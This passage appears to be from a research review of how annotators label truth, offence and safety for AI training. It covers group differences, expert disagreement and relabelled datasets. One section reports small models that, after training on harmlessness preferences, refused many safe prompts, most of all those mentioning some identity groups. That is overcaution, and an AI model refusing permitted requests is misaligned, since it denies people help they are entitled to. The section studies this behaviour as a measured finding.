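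Crowdworkers who knew more about politics agreed with the fact-checkers more, as did those who scored higher on cognitive reflection, a test of whether people question an intuitive but wrong answer, and those who preferred the Democratic Party to the Republican Party. The party difference may have arisen because Republicans were less accurate about these particular articles, or because the fact-checkers shared some of the Democrats' assumptions. Agreement with three fact-checkers cannot show which explanation is right.

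In *Searching for or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments and Reduces Partisan Disagreement* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2023), liberal and conservative crowdworkers judged 374 articles. Some only read the article, some also searched for evidence and submitted the best link they found, and some reviewed links that other workers had submitted. Searching for evidence and reviewing links both reduced the disagreement between liberals and conservatives.

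Workers who did their own searches came closest to journalists' judgements. A panel of 16 or more of them predicted another journalist's rating better than a panel of three journalists did. Having to submit a link also slows people down, so some of the improvement may have come from extra effort rather than from the evidence. This distinction hardly matters to a developer, who can easily get both benefits by requiring a link.

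Characteristics other than political leaning also affect these judgements. In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022) looked for patterns in existing data and then collected new judgements to test those patterns. Workers generally overestimated how truthful statements were. Their belief in science, confidence in their own judgement and feelings about a statement affected their ratings.

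Some of these biases made the labels more accurate. If most workers are too trusting, for example, someone who distrusts a statement for a bad reason may rate it more accurately than a neutral colleague would. Screening out everyone who shows a bias could therefore make the average rating less accurate.

### From headlines to chatbot answers

The benefit of requiring evidence is probably the finding that applies best to other settings, since Hosking and colleagues only told annotators to check facts and still got labels that missed most errors. Crowdworkers also tended to believe too much in both settings, overrating the truth of public statements in the study by Draws and colleagues and underreporting errors in chatbot responses.

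Political balance is less likely to help with most chatbot answers, because it works when people on opposite sides err in opposite directions and their errors cancel out. If a confident tone leads both Democrats and Republicans to overlook an invented medical study, a balanced panel will overlook it too. Balance is a sensible precaution for answers about elections, immigration or gun control, although these experiments tested news articles, not chatbot replies.

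Chatbot answers also lack some of the clues that come with news. Allen and colleagues found that naming an article's publisher slightly improved agreement with fact-checkers, but a chatbot's true and false statements come from the same source, often in the same style. Searching may also be less useful, because someone may already have corrected a widely spread false story, whereas a model can invent a citation that nobody has written about.

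The crowds that rivalled journalists also had at least 16 members, while OpenAI usually had one contractor label each comparison for InstructGPT. A single reply may contain a dozen claims that all need checking. If 16 people each checked all twelve, they would make 192 judgements, or more than 14 hours of work at the slower pace in the Google DeepMind study.

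## Studies comparing how different groups judge offence and harm

Judgements of offence and harm usually cannot be checked against an independent right answer, as many factual judgements can, so studies compare the judgements of different groups. These judgements vary with political leaning, as judgements of truth do, and with race, gender, country and personal beliefs.

### Beliefs, identity and the kind of text

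In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 American crowdworkers rate 15 social media posts from 1 to 5 for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts expressed anti-Black views without slurs, five were ordinary posts in African American English, and five contained swearwords that did not refer to any group. The workers then answered questions about their background, politics and beliefs. The table shows the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, between these answers and the workers' ratings of offensiveness.

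| Annotator's characteristic | Anti-Black posts | Posts with swearwords |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | 0.25 |

Conservative workers were more lenient than liberals about anti-Black posts but stricter about swearing. A developer therefore cannot adjust for workers' politics with a single correction.

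Race had a much weaker effect than beliefs. Black workers rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 for offensiveness on average, while white workers rated them 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black worker would rate these posts higher than a randomly chosen white worker about 58% of the time. Racist beliefs account for 26% of the variation in ratings and politics for 14%, calculated by squaring each correlation. On the same scale, race accounts for about 1%, partly because only 13% of the workers were Black.

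The figure for racist beliefs needs some caution. The questionnaire measured denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and one of the posts described anti-Black racism as not "that big of a deal". Anyone who agrees with that post will score high on the questionnaire and also find the post inoffensive, so the correlation partly reflects the same opinion measured twice. Race may also affect ratings partly through beliefs, in which case a strong correlation with beliefs does not make race irrelevant.

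Sap and colleagues found no significant difference between white and Black workers' ratings of how offensive posts in African American English were, though they had expected white workers to give higher ratings. Workers with more racist beliefs rated these posts as slightly more racist (correlation 0.09).

In a second experiment, which was closer to ordinary labelling, 173 annotators rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. People with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, but political leaning no longer had a significant effect on those ratings. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. The experiment used one question to measure each belief instead of a full questionnaire, which would weaken any correlation. Even so, the large correlations from 15 hand-picked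 posts are probably a poor guide to what a developer would find in a typical dataset.

### Experience of harassment

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 American crowdworkers rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Workers rated the comments in sets of 20, and the researchers kept recruiting until every comment had five ratings.

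The five people disagreed on 85% of the comments, but a single dissenter counted as disagreement, so the figure can be high even when most of them agree. If each person had an 80% chance of giving a comment its usual label, all five would agree only about a third of the time. The researchers also made disagreement more likely by taking half of the comments from the range of scores where a pilot group had agreed least.

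Holding other characteristics constant, LGBTQ+ people had 1.64 times the odds of rating a comment toxic. If other people rated 40% of comments toxic, LGBTQ+ people would rate 52% toxic. People who had experienced harassment themselves were also more likely to rate comments toxic. But people who regularly saw others being targeted had only 0.78 times the odds, which would lower a 40% rate to 34%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that these people had become desensitised. They may instead have been more tolerant to begin with, and so stayed on websites that others left. A single survey cannot show which explanation is right.

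### Annotators from the groups under discussion

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared three pools of American annotators aged 18 to 35. One pool identified as African American, another as LGBTQ and the third as neither. All three labelled the same online comments, many of which mentioned these groups. Differences between their labels therefore can't be due to different material, as they could be in STAR, where members of a targeted group and outsiders mostly read different conversations.

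The screening test was also better suited to the purpose than one that rewards agreement with a developer's staff. Candidates had to answer at least 75% of the questions correctly, but the researchers left out ambiguous examples about the two groups because including them could have removed the differences they wanted to measure.

Annotators' identity had a statistically significant effect on how they labelled comments about identity. Significance depends on both the number of ratings and the size of the difference, so a developer cannot infer from this result alone how many labels would change with different annotators. Goyal and colleagues argue that annotators with relevant experience can notice insults that outsiders miss and recognise harmless expressions that outsiders mistake for insults. More accurate labels could therefore be stricter or more lenient, so a pool's average toxicity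 rating does not show whether its annotators have this advantage.

### How DICES was made

DICES allows a closer look at group differences because many people judged every item. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. All 123 annotators lived in the United States, and the researchers aimed for equal numbers in each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups.

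For each conversation, annotators judged the chatbot's last reply on 16 questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. A single "yes" made the overall label "unsafe", so small error rates on each question can add up, as with BeaverTails. The median conversation took two minutes, so the whole job took nearly 12 hours, long enough that tiredness could have affected the labels.

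Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 annotators for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This changed the panel's make-up. Their published counts imply that they removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and none of the 22 Latino annotators. Just over 60% of the remaining 104 annotators' overall labels were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

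Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that the team also treated unusually frequent disagreement with other annotators as a warning sign. The team then inspected each flagged annotator's answers by hand. That check probably spared some careful people with uncommon views, but flagging people for disagreement is risky in a dataset built to preserve it.

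### Race, gender and age together

Homan and colleagues combined these labels with those from a companion set of 990 conversations, which people in the United States and India had rated. The combined data contain 1,340 conversations and 252 annotators. To separate the influences on a label, the researchers fitted multilevel models, which give every annotator and every conversation a separate baseline:

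*label* = overall level + annotator's strictness + conversation's risk + effects of race, gender, age and education

The term for strictness keeps the model from mistaking one person's labelling habits for a group's.

Race alone had little clear effect on safety judgments, but some combinations of race and gender had a clearer one. South Asian women were more likely than White annotators to call conversations unsafe, while East Asian women had about 54% lower odds of doing so than White men. If White men flagged 30% of conversations, East Asian women would flag about 17%. However, the combined data included only 24 East Asian annotators, counting both men and women. The finding that Indigenous annotators reacted most strongly to severe content is based on only ten people.

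The direction of the age effect is unclear. The paper reports that each older age group gave 35% fewer "safe" ratings, but it also describes younger annotators as more likely to choose "unsafe". Both can be true only if older annotators chose "unsure" more often, and nothing in the paper suggests that they did.

Homan and colleagues illustrate the racial differences with a conversation in which the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offers to wait. Of the 23 Black annotators, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators. A real difference is plausible here, given the history of lynching in the United States. But the 34-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points, and some large gaps will arise by chance among hundreds of conversations.

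The model that allowed race to interact with other characteristics predicted how a person would label a particular conversation about as well as the model that did not. The interactions still help describe how groups differed.

### Agreement within and between groups

A group can have a shared outlook without being stricter or more lenient on average. To look for this, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework to Assess (Dis)agreement Among Diverse Rater Groups*, compared agreement inside each DICES group with agreement between its members and everyone else:

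group association = agreement within the group ÷ agreement with outsiders

A value above 1 means members of a group agree with one another more than with outsiders. The researchers tested each value by repeatedly shuffling the annotators' demographic profiles and checking how often random groups produced a value as extreme.

White men had the highest value, 0.218 / 0.173 = 1.26, and were the only group whose result remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. They chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Asian women had a value of 0.54, so they agreed with outsiders more than with one another. Neither age nor gender produced significant results on its own.

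Both of these groups had only nine members. Prabhakaran and colleagues advise developers to prioritise diversity of race and gender over diversity of age, because the highest value for any combination of race and gender was larger than the highest for any age group. But the largest of ten values from small groups will usually exceed the largest of three values from bigger groups, even if all the differences are due to chance.

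Agreement within the groups was low. Even among White men, alpha was only about 0.22, so hiring annotators from one demographic group would not have produced consistent labels.

### The crowd and the safety experts

DICES also includes labels from the in-house experts who write the safety guidelines. The crowd's majority disagreed with them on 34% of conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe" on 30%, while the reverse was true on only 4%. The researchers had aimed for an even mix of safe and unsafe conversations. If the experts labelled half of them unsafe, the crowd labelled three in five of those safe.

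Some of the gap comes from majority voting. If 45% of annotators consider a reply unsafe, the majority label is still "safe". Flagging every conversation that at least 30% of annotators found unsafe would probably catch more of those the experts flagged, but would also raise more false alarms.

The experts' labels are good evidence of whether a reply breaks the rules the experts wrote, but not of how the public reacts to it. Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor (2023) found in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* that disagreements between the two sets of labels followed patterns in the structure and content of the conversations and in the reasons for the ratings. They argue against automatically treating the expert labels as the truth.

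DICES cannot show how reliable the experts are. One expert chose each label, and a pool of five then verified it. People checking a colleague's decision may accept a label they would not have chosen themselves. Independent labels from two or more experts would have shown how often they disagreed.

### Inferring an annotator's rule from the labels

Oesterling and colleagues built annotator policy models, which offer one way to study why people disagree. A language model first records which concepts appear in each conversation, such as a false claim by the user. An algorithm then looks for short combinations of concepts that reproduce one person's "unsafe" labels. A rule might be "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject". Conversations that match no rule count as safe.

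The researchers first tested the method on language models. They told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules reflected the difference. On two public safety datasets, inferred rules matched 71% to 83% of the labels from five language models. People may apply their rules less consistently than models do, so these results do not show how well the method works for human annotators.

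DICES compared each annotator's rules with rules inferred from the experts' labels. It found that some annotators judged the user instead of the chatbot, some objected to a change of subject, and some marked a reply unsafe because it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. In the last case, the chatbot had not endorsed anything, but its question could have encouraged the user to continue.

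In all of these patterns, annotators were stricter than the experts. But where majority and expert labels differed, the majority label was the more lenient one far more often, so these patterns explain little of the gap. The models also cannot represent a reason for leniency, because their rules can only mark a conversation as unsafe.

Oesterling and colleagues also inferred rules from each demographic group's majority labels. For example, annotators with a college education objected when the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, while those with less education accepted it. But this rule covered only one conversation, so it may not apply to others. The analysis also included the 19 annotators whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed, so some of the rules may reflect careless clicking.

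For most groups, the models identified conversations that the group's majority considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding these groups' rules to a model trained on the majority vote. This would preserve objections that voting discards, but any one group's rule could then classify a reply as unsafe for everyone. If a group's rule came from misunderstanding the task, the combined model would repeat the mistake.

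### Comparisons across countries

DICES's main panel was entirely American. *D3CODE* (Davani and colleagues, 2024) asked about 4,300 people in 21 countries how offensive they found some 4,600 texts. Roughly 30 people from different countries rated each text, so the differences between countries did not come from people reading different texts. In *DIVE* (2025), 636 people in Britain and the United States rated the safety of about 1,000 AI-generated images, with about 32 ratings per image. These numbers nearly match those of the image study by Wang and colleagues, so the two studies probably share annotators and should not count as independent evidence.

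Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed both datasets along with six others. These eight were the only datasets they found, among 1,062 candidate records, that recorded both annotators' demographics and a geographic background such as country of birth. They assigned each annotator to a cultural zone based on the World Values Survey, which groups countries by how respondents answer questions about religion, authority and self-expression. A zone can include distant countries, such as the Philippines and Guatemala.

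The researchers used models with separate baselines for annotators and items, like the DICES models, and tested whether adding information about the annotators improved the fit.

| Information added | Datasets in which fit improved significantly | Average reduction in variation between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender and, where available, ethnicity | 6 of 8 | 5.25% |
| Cultural zone | 6 of 8 | 5.08% |

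Adding cultural zone to a model that already included demographics also improved predictions in six datasets. These differences are real but leave most of the variation unexplained. If annotators' personal flagging rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, removing 5% of the variance reduces it to about 9.7 points. In D3CODE, age and gender reduced the variation by only 0.8%, although missing information about ethnicity may be part of the reason.

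Small average effects can hide strong disagreement about particular items. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that for roughly 10% of items, annotators chosen without regard to culture would probably choose the label "safe", but people with one set of cultural values would consider the item unsafe. When few people from a culture have rated an item, some of these disagreements will be due to chance, so a developer should collect more labels before treating the item as culturally sensitive.

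In *Pluralis v0.1*, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) instead wrote test items around local laws and customs. Their dataset has 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan, each combining a short text with an image. One prompt asks whether to give the clock in its image as a gift. A chatbot that says yes could cause offence without endangering anyone, because in Chinese the phrase for giving a clock sounds almost the same as one for attending a funeral. Another image, of an e-cigarette in a suitcase, raises a safety question because Singapore bans e-cigarettes. Annotators therefore label safety and cultural appropriateness separately.

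Three local annotators judged each reply in the labelled sample. Alpha was between 0.91 and 1.00 in Bangladesh and Singapore, but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. Annotators in Korea agreed closely about English prompts (above 0.9) and much less about Korean ones (about 0.5). A vendor's annotators handled the English prompts and members of the research team handled the Korean ones, so the language may not have caused the difference.

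Three annotators can also agree closely without being representative of their country. In India, the Hindi and Tamil groups each had four annotators, all of them Hindu. They could agree perfectly about a religious insult and still miss what a Muslim reader would find offensive. Pluralis can be used to test a chatbot on particular local rules, but nearly all its prompts differ between countries, so unlike D3CODE it cannot measure how people in different countries judge the same reply.

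### Group differences and individual predictions

Some researchers use results like these to argue for more diverse panels, because a majority vote can hide some groups' views. At the rates in DICES, a panel with four White annotators for every Black one would give the lynching conversation about 43% "unsafe" labels, short of a majority, while a panel with equal numbers would give it 53%.

Others object that demographics are poor predictors of how a person will label something. Orlikowski and colleagues argued this in 2023 and again in 2025, when they found that annotators' own past behaviour was more informative. Saakyan and colleagues cite the 2025 work and also report that moral values predicted labels better than demographics in Davani and colleagues' research. Kumar and colleagues' data also support the objection. Adjusting an automated toxicity detector's threshold for each individual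 improved its accuracy by 86% on average, compared with 22% when they adjusted it for demographic groups. However, a threshold fitted to one person's few ratings can also fit chance variation in those ratings, so these figures may overstate the advantage of individual adjustment.

Both sides can be right. Suppose 200 people from group A and 800 from group B judge a certain kind of joke. Some are strict and call such jokes unsafe 90% of the time, while the rest are lenient and do so 10% of the time.

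| | Strict | Lenient | "Unsafe" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 125 | 75 | 60% |
| Group B | 300 | 500 | 40% |
| Everyone | 425 | 575 | 44% |

Most labels from group A are "unsafe", but most labels overall are "safe", so a gold label set by majority vote omits group A's usual judgement.

Suppose a developer wants to predict one person's label for one of these jokes. Guessing "safe" for everybody is right 56% of the time, and guessing "unsafe" for group A and "safe" for group B raises that to only 60%. Guessing from whether the person is strict or lenient is right 90% of the time. Group membership accounts for just 4% of the variation in people's flagging rates, which is close to the averages Saakyan and colleagues found in real data.

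A developer who wants to know how often members of a group object to a joke has to recruit enough of them and keep their labels separate. The developer should predict a particular annotator's labels from that person's earlier ones, because assuming that an individual shares the group's average view is an error, known as the ecological fallacy. In the example, this assumption would be wrong for 75 of the 200 people in group A.

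Values and habits predict labels better, but they take more work to measure because annotators must first complete questionnaires or label extra items. Knowing them also does not settle whose view should count. A developer who learns that an annotator denies the existence of racism would still have to decide whether that person's opinion of an anti-Black post should count as much as anyone else's.

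### When psychiatrists disagree

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* tested whether hiring specialists avoids these disputes. Three certified psychiatrists each rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. They first spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising together, then independently scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including the severity of potential harm, empathy and whether the reply made the AI's limits clear.

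The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers commonly treat as the minimum. For severity of harm it was 0.19. If a single rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* psychiatrists' ratings has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

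Averaging the ratings of three psychiatrists raises the reliability for severity to 0.41. Reaching 0.75, the usual threshold for "excellent", would take 14 psychiatrists. Their average would be stable, but it might not represent any one psychiatrist's view.

The psychiatrists disagreed most clearly about the AI's limits. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2, and explained in an interview that to score high, a reply had to explicitly remind the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another accepted a reply that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Both standards are understandable, and more careful reading would not make the two psychiatrists agree.

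The harm ratings are harder to interpret because the paper defines 5 as the best score on every scale but later treats high harm scores as a sign of greater harm. The psychiatrist who was strictest overall gave average scores of 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. It seems more likely that 5 means harmless. If so, that psychiatrist found almost nothing dangerous, and the paper's claim that this person saw the most harm is wrong. Reliability would also be low partly because ratings so close to the top of the scale barely differ between replies, just as kappa is low when harmful outputs are rare.

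The researchers also report that disagreement was greatest for suicide and self-harm, but in their figures it was slightly greater for replies that might reinforce hallucinations, with an average deviation of 0.602 points compared with 0.598 for suicide. The lowest figure was 0.461, for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), so even the largest difference between subjects was small on a five-point scale.

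The researchers concluded from the interviews that one psychiatrist put safety first, another cared most about whether the user would seek help, and the third emphasised cultural context. Because only one psychiatrist held each framework, the study cannot separate the effect of a professional framework from that of personal strictness. Testing whether psychiatrists who share a framework agree would require several with each framework to rate the same replies.

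Specialists are still necessary when a label depends on knowledge that other annotators lack, such as whether a dose is dangerous. But a developer that hires one psychiatrist to define a good reply adopts that person's standards, probably without knowing how they differ from another psychiatrist's.

A developer could avoid some of the disagreement by separating factual questions from policy questions. Psychiatrists should rarely disagree about whether a reply says that it comes from an AI. The developer should decide openly whether every reply to a distressed person must say so, after hearing from clinicians who disagree.

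## Relabelled datasets and repeated judgements

A developer who doubts a set of labels can ask someone to label the items again. A changed label may correct an error, but the second annotator may also have followed a different rule or held a different opinion. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) raises the question of who gets to decide that an annotation is incorrect. A second label cannot by itself settle whether the first was wrong, so it helps to know whether the question, the annotator or both changed between rounds.

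### Replies that crowdworkers preferred as less harmful

Developers have trained more than 200 models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains the comparisons that Bai and colleagues described. In the red-teaming part, the preferred reply is the one that crowdworkers considered less harmful. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 400 conversations to develop categories, then labelled a random 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 preferred replies.

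| Category | What the model did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Misunderstood, repeated the question or produced nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answered the harmful request or insulted a minority group | 43.7% |

The 43.7% is not an error rate, because the audit made an absolute judgement where the crowdworkers had made a comparison. If one reply gives five steps for stealing a car and the other gives two, a crowdworker who prefers the shorter one has answered correctly, although both replies are harmful. The audit's results support Bai and colleagues' own complaint that the data contain few good responses to hostile users.

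With a sample this large, sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points either way. The auditors' judgement is a bigger concern, because they labelled each conversation only once and so could not measure how often they would have agreed. Some attackers also asked innocent questions, such as what the model would write in alphabet soup. A sensible answer to such a question is not a refusal, a failure or a harm, so it had no obvious category.

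### What models learned from those preferences

Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three small, older models on different versions of the dataset. They chose models without extensive safety training so they could attribute any new caution to the data. One version contained only the helpfulness comparisons, one was the full dataset, and one left out every conversation whose prompt mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". The table shows how often the models refused safe and unsafe prompts from XSTest, a test for excessive caution.

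| Model | Helpfulness data only: safe, unsafe | Full dataset: safe, unsafe | Identity terms removed: safe, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1%, 0.1% | 33.7%, 61.2% | 23.2%, 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1%, 1.4% | 16.0%, 44.2% | 17.2%, 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1%, 1.0% | 26.0%, 62.5% | 21.4%, 59.3% |

Adding the harmlessness data made all three models refuse many more unsafe prompts, but also many safe ones. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a model that apologised for not understanding could count as refusing. In many of the dataset's preferred replies, the assistant failed to understand the prompt, so some of the apparent gain in safety may come from models learning to respond as if they were confused.

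Refusals also depended on which group a prompt mentioned. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts about African Americans but 20% of those about older people. Removing conversations that contained identity terms made two of the three models refuse fewer safe prompts. All three also refused fewer unsafe prompts, so having less safety data may have made them less cautious in general. Removing the same number of conversations at random would have shown how much the identity terms themselves mattered.

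None of these models was trained on the auditors' new labels, so the experiment shows the effect of training on the original dataset, but not whether training only on "acceptable" replies would produce a better model.

### New labels for difficult prompts

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on new labels for prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training safety classifiers. Six university students did the relabelling. For each prompt, they wrote a sentence about what the user wanted, then rated the prompt's harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers reduced to "safe" or "harmful". The study collected 1,724 usable annotations of 1,275 prompts.

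The students' labels differed from the originals on 27.5% of prompts. They changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. This rate does not apply to WildGuardMix as a whole, because the researchers had chosen prompts that were hard to classify. An earlier set of classifiers had put the chance of harm for these prompts between 35% and 65%. About 70% of these prompts were adversarial, meaning the user might hide a request inside a story or role-play.

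The students also often disagreed with one another. On prompts that several of them labelled, kappa was 0.55, which corresponds to disagreement on about 22% of prompts if they used the two labels about equally often. In that case, replacing one student with another would have changed nearly as many labels as replacing the original labels did, so most of the 27.5% could be ordinary disagreement between annotators. The researchers removed 11.4% of annotations, mostly because students had flagged the prompt as unusable or too ambiguous. Agreement would probably have been lower if they had kept these annotations.

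To test whether the new labels were more useful, Ferrao and colleagues trained the same classifier on the same prompts with each set of labels. They measured its accuracy with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags):

*F*₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average F1 on held-out tests rose from 0.800 with the original labels to 0.811 with the students' labels. Adding the students' descriptions of what users wanted raised it to 0.822.

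An improvement of 0.011 is small for a change to more than a quarter of the labels, and it could be chance. When the researchers ran another training method ten times with different training examples, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.010 to 0.013. That method is not directly comparable, but it suggests how much scores can vary without better labels. Training several times on each set of labels would give a clearer answer. The result is weak evidence that the students' labels were better for training, and it does not show that any particular changed label was a correction.

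### Errors and ambiguity in factual data

Factual labels should be easier to correct, at least when the task is to compare a statement with a given source. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) examined 640 items from four such datasets. Four language models voted on each item. When the vote contradicted the original label, two of the researchers read the item without seeing the label or the vote, then discussed any disagreement.

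The published percentages imply that the models disputed 182 labels and the researchers changed 84 of them, or 13% of the sample. The share of labels changed ranged from 6.2% for a dataset of paraphrases to 21.2% for one of dialogues. One plainly wrong label marked the statement "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with a source that described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016.

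Other cases were less clear. Before their discussions, the two researchers agreed on only 75.7% of the items they reviewed. Marking every disputed label as either right or wrong can therefore make a debatable label look like an error.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, separated ambiguous items from wrong labels. They took 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, used language models to find 344 suspicious labels, and had two people inspect each one. They judged 117 labels wrong (6.7% of all items) and 159 items ambiguous (9.1%), and found that the models were wrong about the other 68. One ambiguous item depended on knowing that "United" and the "Red Devils" both mean the football club Manchester United. An annotator who knew this would find the statement supported, but one who didn't might reasonably disagree.

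Both teams looked for errors only where a label conflicted with model outputs. If the models and the original annotators made the same mistake, nobody reviewed it. Reviewing a random sample of the remaining labels would have shown how common such mistakes were.

### How corrected labels change model scores

Nahum and colleagues scored nine models against both the original and the corrected labels. Four of them show the pattern:

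| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier first trained on similar tasks | 87% | 87% |
| DeBERTa-v3 classifier | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 83% |
| GPT-4 | 73% | 83% |

The DeBERTa classifier fell from second place to sixth. The researchers had trained it on other items from the same datasets without correcting their labels, so it may have learned the original annotators' mistakes.

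The correction method favours the language models, because the researchers changed a label only if the joint vote of the four models had contradicted it. The vote's agreement with the labels could therefore not fall, and it rose from 458 of the 640 items (72%) to 542 (85%) after the review. If 5% of the 458 undisputed labels were also wrong, the vote would be wrong on those 23 items too, and its true accuracy would be 81%. The score of GPT-4o, which was not part of the vote, rose almost as much, but GPT-4o may share some mistakes with GPT-4, which was one of the four models.

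Removing ambiguous items can raise scores as much as correcting label errors does. In Seo and colleagues' study, doing both raised the score of OpenAI's o1 from 72.7 to 85.4. On the ambiguous items, o1 scored only 9.4 against the original labels. If these scores are treated as simple accuracy, removing those items accounts for about half of the rise.

Seo and colleagues were surprised that strong models did so badly on ambiguous items, and suggested that benchmarks follow different conventions for them. A simpler explanation is that an item could enter the ambiguous group only if at least one strong model had rejected its original label, and other strong models would tend to reject it too.

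Changes to the marking rules are also easy to mistake for corrections. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, which has 4,326 short factual questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced it to 1,000 questions in several steps and reported the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after each one. The score combines the model's accuracy on all the questions with its accuracy on those it attempted.

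| Stage | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Similar questions removed, topics balanced, some publishers' sites excluded | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Conflicting sources resolved or questions removed | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Ranges accepted for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Easiest questions removed | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The team removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because their sources conflicted or they had no single clear answer, and corrected some others. These changes raised the score by 2.5 points, and accepting approximate numbers added another 1.9. For example, the listed answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282, and a model that replied 8,333 was wrong under the old rule but right under the new one. Accepting approximate numbers is reasonable for a test of general knowledge, but it changes how precise an answer must be rather than correcting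 a factual error.

The last step removed 73 questions that a group of leading models had all answered correctly. If Gemini 2.5 Pro also got them all right, removing them would lower its score from 58.4 to 55.4, which almost exactly matches the observed drop. Comparing only the first and last scores would suggest that cleaning the benchmark had made hardly any difference.

Selecting difficult questions also affected comparisons between models. Haas and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o's score then fell by 3.5 points and two newer Claude models' scores fell by 4.0 and 4.4, while the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose by 2.9. To isolate the effect of the corrected answers, the team would have to score every model on the same questions with both the old and new answers.

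### The same annotator, twice

None of these projects asked the original annotators to label the items again. *TOXIFRENCH* (Delaval, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this for a dataset of comments from French online forums. Its main annotator relabelled 500 comments, half of them toxic, and gave the same answer 97% to 98% of the time. A second annotator agreed with the first on about 90%.

These figures suggest that lapses alone would make two people disagree on only roughly 2% to 3% of comments if they had the same standard and were as consistent as the main annotator. The actual rate was 10%, so about three-quarters of the disagreement probably came from a lasting difference in judgement. The second annotator agreed on 97% of the comments that the first had called toxic, which implies agreement on only about 83% of the others. This suggests that the second annotator was stricter rather than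 careless.

Delaval and colleagues conclude that no classifier is likely to exceed about 90% accuracy on their data. That figure is a better guide to how often another person would accept a classifier's decisions than to the highest accuracy it could reach. Accuracy here means agreement with the main annotator's labels, and a classifier that learned this person's standard could in principle match them 97% of the time.

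The test involved only one annotator, who may have remembered some comments. Short forum comments may also be easier to judge consistently than long chatbot replies.

### Harm ratings of reworded requests

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions, asked at different times, were only weakly correlated. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels used to train AI models also come from people with no settled opinion on what they were asked.

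Some of their evidence comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated, so differences between people cannot explain the results. They found seven pairs, and one researcher judged that three of these made the same request in different words. Across those three, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

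| Subject of the pair | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
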